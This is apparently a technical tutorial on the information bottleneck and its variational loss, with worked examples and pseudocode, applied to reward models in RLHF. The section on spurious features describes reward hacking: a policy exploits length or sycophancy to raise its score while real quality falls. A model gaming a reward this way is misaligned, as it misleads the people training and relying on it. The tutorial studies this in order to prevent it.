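# Training with an information bottleneck, and what a reward model keeps of its inputs

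## What the information bottleneck trades, and what a reward model is

The information bottleneck is an objective for learning a compact summary of data. The data consist of an input X, such as the text of an answer, and a target Y to predict from it, such as whether a reader will like the answer. The summary is a representation Z, which can be anything a program computes from X, such as a cluster number, a short list of features, or the activations in one layer of a neural network. Z scores higher the more information it carries about Y and lower the more it carries about X. A good Z therefore keeps what helps predict Y and little else.

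Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the idea in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), with problems such as speech recognition and protein folding in mind. Other researchers later turned it into a loss for neural networks, and more recently used it to build reward models, the networks that stand in for human judges when a chatbot is trained.

### Measuring information

Information theory measures knowledge by how far it narrows down the possibilities. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, give the rule of thumb that ruling out half of the probability is worth exactly one bit. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits that its outcome supplies:

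H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. Machine-learning code usually uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after someone has observed B. Mutual information is the size of the drop:

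I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Pinkard and Waller illustrate mutual information with objects in an urn. If an object is equally likely to be any of four colours, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its colour. If seeing its shape always narrows the colour to two equally likely options, 1 bit remains, so shape and colour share 1 bit of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric and, unlike correlation, captures any kind of dependence, so it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also keeps its meaning for continuous variables, for which entropy is harder to interpret. This matters because the representations inside neural networks are lists of real numbers.

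The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. It can be read as the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to record draws from p with a code designed for q. For the nine-in-ten coin and a code designed for a fair one, that is 0.53 bits. For a fair coin and a code designed for the nine-in-ten one, it is 0.74 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

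The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average, over inputs x, of the KL divergence from p(z|x), the distribution of Z given that input, to p(z), the distribution of Z over all inputs. If every input leads to the same distribution over Z, every term in the average is zero and Z contains no information about X. The neural-network version of the bottleneck relies on this identity.

If a program computes Z from X without access to Y, then Z adds no information about Y once X is known. Statisticians write this as the chain Y–X–Z. It implies the data processing inequality: I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y) or I(X;Z). Suppose X is a copy of a fair bit Y with a 10% chance of error, and Z is a copy of X with an independent 10% chance of error. X carries 0.53 bits about Y. Z disagrees with Y 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits about it, and no further computation on Z can recover the difference.

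### The 1999 objective

The standard theory of lossy compression requires an engineer to specify a distortion measure, a rule for how bad each kind of error is, before working out which details to discard. Nobody knows the right rule for speech. Tishby and colleagues addressed this problem by letting a second variable, Y, determine what counts as relevant. For example, a speaker's accent is mostly irrelevant if Y is the transcript, but much of it is relevant if Y is the speaker's identity. Speech can be compressed a lot when Y is the transcript, because a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave it came from.

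As a constrained problem, the objective is to choose the mapping from X to Z so as to

maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ C,

where C is a budget in bits. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, write it this way round. The 1999 paper has the mirror image, with the information about Y fixed and the bits about X as few as possible, and a footnote in which its authors call the two forms completely equivalent. Some such limit is necessary. Without one, the data processing inequality guarantees that a plain copy, Z = X, does at least as well as anything else, and a copy summarises nothing.

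A standard step in optimisation swaps the hard limit for a price:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The penalty weight β sets how much information about Y each extra bit about X must add to be worth keeping. At β = 0.1, it must add at least a tenth of a bit. At β = 0 there is no penalty for keeping information about X, and as β rises the best Z holds less of it. Alemi and colleagues describe the second term as encouraging Z to "forget" X.

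Papers differ on which term β multiplies. Tishby and colleagues (1999) minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), which puts the weight on the prediction term. In their version, β = 0 sends every input to a single point and a very large β preserves arbitrarily fine detail, the reverse of the behaviour above. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) use both conventions in their tutorial, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. One weight is the reciprocal of the other, so a β of 10 on I(Z;Y) is equivalent to a β of 0.1 on I(X;Z). From here on, β multiplies I(X;Z), so a larger β means more compression.

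Solving the problem exactly requires knowing the full joint distribution of X and Y. Tishby and colleagues derived equations that the best mapping must satisfy, and a procedure that iterates them when the variables take finitely many values. The problem is also tractable when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Text and images fit neither case, so Alemi and colleagues replaced both terms with bounds that a network can compute during training.

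### A worked example with two bits

Let X consist of two independent fair bits. One records whether an answer is good (the quality bit), and the other records whether it uses bullet points (the formatting bit). Let Y be a reader's binary verdict, which matches the quality bit 90% of the time.

X carries 2 bits. Y has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.47 bits comes from the reader's inconsistency, so X contains 0.53 bits of information about Y. No representation of X can contain more, by the data processing inequality. The table lists five candidates for Z and their scores, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), at three values of β.

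| Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.47 | −0.87 |
| Quality bit only | 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Quality bit with 10% random errors | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Formatting bit only | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the formatting bit halves the information kept without making predictions worse, so keeping only the quality bit scores better than keeping both bits at every β above zero. Compressing further does make predictions worse. Even so, at β = 0.5 a deliberately blurred copy of the quality bit scores better than a clean one, and at β = 0.7 the best option in the table is to keep nothing.

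In statistics, a representation Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The first two rows, both bits together and the quality bit alone, are sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient one carries less information about X, and here only the quality bit is minimal. These classical definitions are all-or-nothing and apply to deterministic functions of X. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy present the bottleneck as relaxing both restrictions by letting Z include randomness, like the blurred copy in the third row, and lose a little information about Y in return for a shorter summary.

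This example was easy because the input was already separated into a useful bit and a useless one. In real text, quality, length, tone and layout are mixed together, and a network has to find a Z that separates them.

### Reward models

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 as an example. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model gives the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

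The basic recipe for turning such a model into an assistant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: developers train the model on examples of good answers, until it can follow a user's request.
2. Reward modelling: people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices.
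3. Reinforcement learning: the language model, now called the policy, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Modern training also uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in domains where a developer can check the answer. Lambert says RLHF is used for what is hard to check, largely the style of language and preferences that are hard to quantify. There, the reward comes from a learned proxy for the true goal. Some methods don't use a separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that one of them, direct preference optimization, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, which leaves no reward model to put a bottleneck on.

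Step 2 uses a list of triples, each made up of a prompt, the response a labeller preferred, and the response the labeller rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating these labels as ground truth. Labellers work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable labellers disagree, and some prefer a confident response even when it is wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of response a, given its prompt. The model sets the probability that a labeller prefers a to b at

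P(a beats b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2.2 points means about 90%. The training loss for a pair in which the labeller chose a over b is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

In nats, the loss is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.11 when the preferred answer leads by 2.2, and 2.3 when it trails by 2.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging this loss over the dataset amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because only differences matter, adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The textbook recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour that results from using it.

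The network is usually a modified language model. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design, which takes the fine-tuned model from step 1 and adds a final linear layer that outputs a single number. Most implementations take that number from the position of the last token, the final fragment of text. A network built to represent nearly everything about a passage therefore produces a score that should depend on only a small part of that information. In bottleneck terms, X is the prompt with its responses, Y is the labeller's choice, and the ordinary loss does not penalize how much information about X the representation between them keeps.

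During step 3, developers commonly subtract a policy KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. Papers often write its weight as β too. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the reward model, whereas the bottleneck's penalty changes what the reward model can respond to.

### Why a reward model should forget part of its input

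A spurious feature is a property of a response that predicts the preference label but isn't what people meant to reward. Length is the standard example, and sycophancy is another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses these two as its representative cases and defines sycophantic bias as a tendency to agree with the user instead of giving reliable or truthful answers.

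A reward model often cannot learn from comparison data which property of an answer caused it to be preferred. If the better answers in a dataset are also the longer ones, a score based on length fits the labels almost as well as one based on quality. Miao and colleagues call the resulting error reward misgeneralization and note that it can happen even with ample training data.

The mistake may hardly show on held-out pairs from the same source. Reinforcement learning exposes it, because the policy can change length and quality separately, and padding an answer is easier than improving it. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while the quality people care about stalls or falls. Miao and colleagues describe a typical course in which real performance improves along with the score at first and then often deteriorates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the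 Era of Large Models* (2026) names the exploitation of writing style, above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

If the score depends on the response only through Z, and Z holds no trace of the formatting bit, the policy gains nothing by adding bullet points. Miao and colleagues built a reward model with a bottleneck for this reason. Developers also don't have to name the offending feature in advance. Many earlier remedies target length specifically, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that strategy: spurious features correlate with one another and carry some real information about quality, so suppressing one leads the policy to exploit the others. A bottleneck penalizes all information about X, so it at least doesn't single out one feature.

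The bottleneck does, however, treat the labels as correct. In the worked example, it could drop the formatting bit without losing information about the verdict because readers ignored formatting. But if readers slightly prefer bullet points, they might approve of a good answer 95% of the time with them and 85% without, and of a poor answer 15% of the time with them and 5% without. The quality bit still carries 0.53 bits about the verdict, but both bits together carry 0.55. Keeping both scores higher than keeping quality alone at β = 0.01, but lower at β = 0.1. A bottleneck can therefore remove a bias that labellers share, but only if the bias adds little information about the verdict relative to the bits needed to represent it, and β is set high enough.

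Compression can also preserve the wrong features. The survey of reward hacking argues that correlations between length and quality are "survivor features" when rich human judgements are reduced to a single score, because length is easier to represent than something as nuanced as conciseness. A bottleneck could have the same problem. A rough measure of length might take one bit and a good judgement of an argument many more, in which case heavy compression would discard the judgement first.

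Mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs, so a Z that carries no information about formatting across the training responses can still change when a response has an extreme layout that none of them had. This matters in RLHF because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward responses unlike those in the dataset. A test of such a reward model therefore has to include what a policy writes after training against it, as well as held-out pairs.

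## Writing the objective as a loss a network can minimise

Gradient descent needs a loss that a program can evaluate on a small batch of examples and differentiate with respect to the network's weights. I(Z;Y) and I(X;Z) don't meet these requirements directly, so Alemi and colleagues replaced them with bounds that do. The resulting objective is the variational information bottleneck, or VIB. "Variational" means that a simpler distribution, chosen or trained by the developer, replaces one that nobody can compute.

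### Why mutual information is out of reach

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain why this makes I(X;Z) useless as a penalty. If X is continuous and the activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. This holds even for a layer much narrower than the input, because a real number can hold unlimited detail in its decimal places. If X is instead one of n distinct training examples, such a network gives each example its own activations for almost every setting of the weights, so I(X;Z) equals log n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 examples. Gradient descent cannot reduce a penalty that is infinite or constant.

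Noise fixes this. Suppose the encoder outputs a distribution and the program draws Z from it at random. Two inputs with similar distributions are then hard to tell apart from Z, and I(X;Z) becomes a finite number that depends on the weights. Computing it still requires p(z), the average of the encoder's output distributions over all inputs:

p(z) = ∫ p(z|x) p(x) dx

Nobody knows p(x) for text. Averaging over a fixed dataset instead takes one term per example, and the average changes with every update to the encoder. I(Z;Y) is no easier to compute because it requires p(y|z), which is found by inverting the encoder with Bayes' rule and depends on both p(x) and the true p(y|x).

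Estimating the two quantities from samples is possible but unreliable. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that the existing lower bounds have either high bias or high variance when the mutual information is large. VIB needs only a lower bound on the term to maximise and an upper bound on the term to minimise, rather than an estimate of either.

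### A decoder bounds I(Z;Y) from below

Write E for an average over the data and the encoder's noise. By definition,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)]

Let q(y|z) be the decoder, a second network that reads z and outputs probabilities for Y. For any z, the KL divergence from p(y|z) to q(y|z) is at least zero. So the average of log p(y|z) is at least the average of log q(y|z), and

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

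The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from p(y|z) to q(y|z), which shrinks as the decoder improves. H(Y) depends only on the labels, so Alemi and colleagues drop it. Flipping the sign of the remaining term gives −E[log q(y|z)], so this half of the bottleneck objective is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. For preference labels, it is the Bradley–Terry loss.

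Dropping H(Y) is harmless when Y is a class label. When Y is a number, however, rescaling it changes the remaining loss but not the mutual information, as Wieczorek and Roth (2020) point out in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*. If the decoder predicts Y with squared error, recording Y in units ten times smaller multiplies the error by 100, which has the same effect as dividing β by 100.

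### A latent prior bounds I(X;Z) from above

The previous section gave I(X;Z) as the average, over inputs, of the KL divergence from p(z|x) to p(z). VIB puts a distribution r(z) with a known formula in place of p(z). This is the latent prior. To see the effect, split the logarithm:

log [p(z|x) / r(z)] = log [p(z|x) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / r(z)]

Averaging both sides over inputs and noise gives

E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

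The left-hand side is the rate. The last term measures the mismatch between the average encoding p(z) and the latent prior r(z). This term is never negative, so the rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The rate equals I(X;Z) only when r(z) = p(z).

Putting the two bounds together gives the VIB loss:

loss = E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

Substituting the two gaps shows what a network minimises in practice:

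loss = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z) + decoder gap + β × prior mismatch

Both extra terms are zero or positive, so the true value of I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) is at least as high as the loss implies. If either bound were in the opposite direction, training could lower the loss by making that bound looser.

The derivation assumes that the encoder receives X but not the label Y. An encoder that received Y could copy it into Z, and the decoder would then predict Y perfectly without learning anything about X.

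### The standard implementation

Alemi and colleagues made the encoder's output a Gaussian distribution and the latent prior a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For each input the encoder outputs K means μᵢ and K standard deviations σᵢ, where K is the number of dimensions of Z. Treating the dimensions as independent given the input makes the covariance matrix diagonal. The KL divergence then has a closed form, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) derives in an appendix:

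KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the penalty, because it has the same distribution for every input to which the encoder assigns these values. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, one dimension adds ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82 nats. Moving the mean away from zero accounts for 0.50 of this, and reducing the noise accounts for 0.32. Once σ is small, each further halving adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

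Random sampling creates a technical obstacle. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works through deterministic operations, and *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains that drawing z directly gives no gradient with respect to the encoder's weights. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness into a separate variable ε, drawn from a standard Gaussian:

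z = μ + σ × ε

Given ε, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ raises z by the same amount, and raising σ changes z in proportion to ε. One sample of ε gives a gradient that is correct on average, so training needs only one each time it visits an example.

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    mu, log_var = encoder(x)               # K numbers each, per input
    sigma = exp(0.5 * log_var)
    eps   = standard_normal(shape of mu)   # fresh noise
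    z     = mu + sigma * eps
    task  = cross_entropy(decoder(z), y)   # in nats, per input
    rate  = 0.5 * sum over K of (mu^2 + sigma^2 - 1 - log_var)
    loss  = mean over minibatch of (task + beta * rate)
    update encoder and decoder to reduce loss
```

The rate is a sum over the dimensions of Z and a mean over the inputs. Code that also averages over the dimensions silently divides β by K, the number of dimensions. With K = 256, a nominal β of 0.001 becomes about 0.000004.

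In the pseudocode, the encoder outputs the logarithm of the variance, which keeps σ positive. Alemi and colleagues instead used σ = ln(1 + exp(s − 5)), where s is the encoder's raw output. With s near zero, σ starts at 0.0067, so the decoder receives an almost clean signal at first, but the penalty starts high, at about 4.5 nats per dimension, or about 1,150 nats for a Z of 256 dimensions. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they replaced the −5 with 0.57. σ then starts near 1, so the noise adds almost nothing to the penalty but can hide a weak signal.

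### How far the rate can exceed the information

The mismatch term can be much larger than the information itself. For example, an encoder could represent a fair coin flip in one dimension, with mean +2 for heads, mean −2 for tails and standard deviation 0.1. For either outcome, the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian prior is ½ (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 3.81 nats. Z can carry at most 0.69 nats, or one bit, about the flip, so the other 3.1 nats are mismatch. The mismatch is large because the distribution of Z, averaged over both outcomes, is a pair of narrow spikes at ±2, whereas the prior puts most of its probability around zero.

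The rate can fall a long way without any loss of information, through a change of either the prior or the encoder:

| Encoder means | Encoder σ | Latent prior | Rate (nats) | I(X;Z) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.1 | Standard Gaussian | 3.81 | 0.69 |
| ±2 | 0.1 | Best single Gaussian (mean 0, σ = 2.0) | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| ±2 | 0.1 | Equal mixture of the two encodings | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ±0.95 | 0.3 | Standard Gaussian | 1.20 | 0.69 |

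In the last row, the encoder has moved its means closer together and added noise, but the sign of z still identifies the coin flip more than 99.9% of the time. A falling rate during training is therefore weak evidence that the network is discarding information, because the encoder may only be making its outputs more like the prior. However, the rate is an upper bound on the information Z carries about the input, so a low rate is strong evidence that Z carries little.

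Hoffman and Johnson published this split of the KL term in 2016 in work on generative models, as *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (2022) recounts. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that trained models usually have this mismatch, with regions that are likely under the prior but almost never occupied. The ImageNet experiments of Alemi and colleagues contain an extreme case, where the estimate of I(X;Z) exceeded 10,000 bits with no penalty. Twenty bits are enough to tell a million images apart, so for a dataset of that size nearly all of this estimate must be mismatch.

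Poole and colleagues give a way to check. The encoder's density p(z|x) is a known formula, so a program can evaluate each sample zᵢ under the encodings of all B inputs in a minibatch:

I(X;Z) ≥ E[ log ( p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ)) ) ]

Leaving xᵢ out of the sum and dividing by B − 1 turns the expression into an upper bound. The true value lies between the two bounds, and neither needs an extra network to compute. The lower bound cannot exceed log B, which is 5.5 nats for a minibatch of 256, so measuring a large amount of information requires a large batch.

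### Choosing the latent prior

With a fixed standard Gaussian prior, the KL term has a closed form. The prior adds no parameters and fixes the scale of Z. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that any prior with independent dimensions also encourages the dimensions of Z to be independent, which some researchers want for its own sake.

A learned prior brings the rate closer to I(X;Z), so that β penalises information more than the shape of the encodings' distribution. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) derives the upper bound for a general approximation to p(z), so the prior doesn't have to be fixed. Learning it doesn't introduce a competing goal either. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) shows, for a related loss, that training the prior with the encoder and decoder fixed amounts to fitting it to the distribution of encodings averaged over inputs.

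Richer priors have done better in experiments. In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024), models with several Gaussian priors for each label did about 2.5% better than models with VIB's fixed prior. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, then learned a mixture of Gaussians during training and outperformed both. The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no closed form, so the program has to estimate it from the sampled z as log p(z|x) − log r(z). A sensible approach is to start with the fixed prior, measure the mismatch with the minibatch bounds, and switch to a learned prior if the mismatch is large.

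### Charging only for what the label does not explain

The rate covers everything that Z carries about X, including the part that predicts Y. The task term rewards that same part. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed charging only for the remainder, the information about X that is left over once Y is known:

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

In the earlier example of answers with a quality bit and a formatting bit, the penalty for keeping the quality bit is 1 bit under the original objective and 0.47 bits under Fischer's.

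This change alone makes no difference to which Z is best. For β between 0 and 1,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) = (1 − β) × [ I(Z;Y) − (β / (1 − β)) I(X;Z|Y) ]

A weight of 0.5 on I(X;Z) is thus equivalent to a weight of 1 on I(X;Z|Y), and a weight of 0.1 to one of 0.11. The difference lies in the bound. Fischer replaces r(z) with b(z|y), a separate latent prior for each label. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves the matching identity for priors that depend on a condition, which here is the label:

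E[KL(p(z|x)‖b(z|y))] = I(X;Z|Y) + E[KL(p(z|y)‖b(z|y))]

Suppose the label in the coin example is the coin flip itself. One prior can then have mean +2 and the other mean −2, both with standard deviation 0.1, which reduces the penalty from 3.81 nats to zero.

Fischer compared the two losses on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained 60 models with the same encoder and classifier architecture: four runs each of an ordinary deterministic network and of each loss at seven weights. The conditional version was more accurate than VIB at every weight, although the minibatch lower bound on I(X;Z) was nearly the same for both. Fischer attributes the higher accuracy to the conditional loss's tighter bound. A crude prior can't explain the result, because his VIB models already used a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians as the prior. However, the comparison used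 only one small dataset, and Fischer invented the method that did better.

He also argues that the conditional penalty is easier to interpret, because its ideal value is zero, while the ideal rate depends on I(X;Y), which is usually unknown. That argument works when the input determines the label, but it is weaker for human preferences. When readers are inconsistent, as in the quality example, any Z that keeps something about quality also keeps some information that the verdict doesn't contain, so the penalty reaches zero only if Z is empty.

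Fischer and Alemi (2020) describe a simple version in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. They replace a classifier's final layer with one that outputs d numbers, f(x), add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and put a linear classifier on top. Each class y has one learned mean, m_y. The KL divergence reduces to ½‖f(x) − m_y‖², so the penalty pulls f(x) towards the mean for its class. The network uses the class means only during training, so it does not need a label to make a prediction.

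### The size of Z and the noise at test time

In a deterministic network, compression comes only from the size of Z. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) reaches this conclusion by letting the encoder's noise shrink to zero. As it does, the information grows without limit, in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the details of a smooth encoder hardly matter. With noise and a penalty, the size only sets the maximum number of dimensions the encoder can use. The encoder can switch off a dimension it doesn't need by setting μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which adds nothing to the penalty.

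This favours a large K, with β controlling the compression. Alemi and colleagues used 256 dimensions for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 1,024 for ImageNet. They also trained a two-dimensional version on MNIST to plot the encodings, and it made more errors. A small Z does make richer distributions practical. Fischer's Z had four dimensions, which let him use a full covariance matrix, with 10 distinct entries. At 256 dimensions, a full matrix would have 32,896, compared with 256 for a diagonal one.

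After training, a developer can keep sampling Z or set the noise to zero and use the mean. Alemi and colleagues averaged predictions over 12 samples when testing robustness to adversarial inputs, and found no noticeable difference when they used the mean instead. Fischer and Alemi used the mean throughout testing. Using the mean takes less computation than averaging over samples and always gives the same output for the same input, which is convenient for a score.

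Using the mean μ(x) in place of a noisy sample Z has a drawback that matters more for a reward model than for a classifier. The rate limits how much information Z carries about the input, but that limit doesn't apply to μ(x), which is a deterministic function of the input. Suppose two responses have means 0.1 apart in a dimension where σ = 1. The noise hides this difference in any single sample, and the difference adds little to the penalty. Without the noise, a linear decoder turns it into a small but perfectly repeatable difference in score, which an optimiser could find.

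### The same loss with the input as its target

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a network that encodes an input as a random Z and reconstructs the input from it. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a weight to the KL term. *Extreme Blind Image Restoration via Prompt-Conditioned Information Bottleneck* (2025) obtains its loss from VIB by setting Y = X:

loss = E[−log q(x|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

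With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the two losses side by side. They have the same KL penalty but different targets, so code for one converts easily into code for the other.

The theory fits less neatly when Y = X, because the exact objective becomes (1 − β) I(X;Z), which favours keeping everything when β is below 1 and nothing when it is above. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a related loss, which it splits into four terms: a constant, (β − 1) times the information in Z, the decoder gap, and β times the prior mismatch. When β is above 1, using Z can lower the loss only if it narrows the decoder gap or the prior mismatch, for instance because the decoder is too weak to model the inputs without Z. *Forget-me-not!* explains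 that if the decoder is flexible enough to model the inputs alone, the model can do well with a Z that carries no information. In VIB the target is separate from the input, so at a suitable β the exact objective can favour keeping some information and discarding the rest.

Alemi and colleagues point out that a VAE and VIB approximate different parts. In a VAE, the prior and decoder define a model of the data, and the encoder approximates that model's inverse. VIB starts from the encoder, and the prior and decoder are the approximations. Changing the prior therefore changes the model in a VAE, but in VIB it changes only how tight the bound is.

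Weights that suit a β-VAE are also a poor guide for VIB, because the losses differ in scale. A reconstruction loss adds up over every pixel or word and can reach hundreds of nats, while a label with ten equally likely classes carries at most 2.3 nats of information, and a preference between two responses carries at most 0.69.

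## How the penalty weight sets the amount of information kept

For any amount of information R that Z keeps about the input, there is a largest amount it can carry about the target. Plotting that best I(Z;Y) against R gives the trade-off curve, f(R). Maximising I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) then means choosing the R at which f(R) − βR is largest, and at that point

f′(R) = β

β is the slope of the trade-off curve at the chosen point. Near that point, each additional nat of information kept about X adds about β nats of information about Y.

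The curve of maximum I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z) starts at zero and rises towards I(X;Y), the upper limit for any Z. It is concave, so each further nat about X adds no more information about Y than the one before, and a larger β moves the optimum to a Z that keeps less information about X. The data processing inequality caps the slope at 1, because Z cannot hold more information about Y than about X. A Z that carries no information is therefore optimal for any data when β is 1 or more.

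### One input and one target

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for variables that are jointly Gaussian. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.) In the simplest case X and Y are single numbers with squared correlation ρ², which is the share of the variance in Y that X explains. The best Z is then a scaled copy of the input plus noise:

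Z = aX + ξ

Here X has variance 1, and ξ is independent Gaussian noise that also has variance 1. Only the gain a remains to be chosen, and the two quantities in the objective are

I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²)

I(Z;Y) = ½ ln(1 + a²) − ½ ln(1 + a²(1 − ρ²))

Differentiating I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) with respect to a² and setting the result to zero gives

a² = (ρ² − β) / (β(1 − ρ²))

If β is at or above ρ², this equation has no positive solution. The best gain is zero and Z is pure noise. If β is below ρ², substituting a² back gives

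I(X;Z) = ½ ln [ρ²(1 − β) / (β(1 − ρ²))]

I(Z;Y) = ½ ln [(1 − β) / (1 − ρ²)]

For ρ² = 0.8, X contains 0.80 nats about Y, and the formulas give:

| β | Gain a | Kept about X (nats) | Gained about Y (nats) | Share of what is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.79 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 19.9 | 2.99 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 63.2 | 4.15 | 0.80 | 99.9% |

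At β = 0.5, keeping another 0.1 nats about X would increase the penalty by 0.05 but add only 0.048 nats about Y. The previous 0.1 nats increased the penalty by the same amount and added 0.052 nats about Y.

Nearly all of the change in prediction happens between β = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Below that, each tenfold cut in β adds about 1.15 nats of information about X and almost none about Y, so the extra information describes the input more precisely but barely improves prediction.

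Dividing Z by its standard deviation gives the kind of encoding that the standard VIB implementation produces. The encoder's σ is then 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 0.17 at β = 0.1. Averaged over inputs, the encodings follow a standard Gaussian exactly, so the prior mismatch is zero and the rate equals the information, which is true in few other cases.

A weak signal needs a much smaller β. Chechik and colleagues plot the objective for an input that explains 5% of the variance in the target, so the threshold is 0.05. At β = 0.067, above the threshold, the best gain is zero. At β = 0.01 there are two equally good solutions, which are mirror images because flipping the sign of a does not change the information in Z. Even at this lower β, Z keeps 0.83 nats about the input and only 0.02 nats about the target.

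### Several directions, dropping out one at a time

When X and Y are lists of numbers, the same formulas apply separately to each of several weighted sums of the inputs, called directions. Canonical correlation analysis finds these directions by looking for the weighted sum of inputs that correlates best with some weighted sum of targets, then the next best that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each direction has its own squared correlation ρᵢ² and drops out of Z when β reaches that value.

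Chechik and colleagues illustrate this with four directions whose squared correlations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Together they carry 1.73 nats about Y.

| β | Kept in each direction (nats) | Total kept about X | Total gained about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.90, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 1.30, 0.20, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.79, 0.69, 0.27, 0 | 2.75 | 1.34 |
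| 0.05 | 2.57, 1.47, 1.05, 0.37 | 5.47 | 1.63 |

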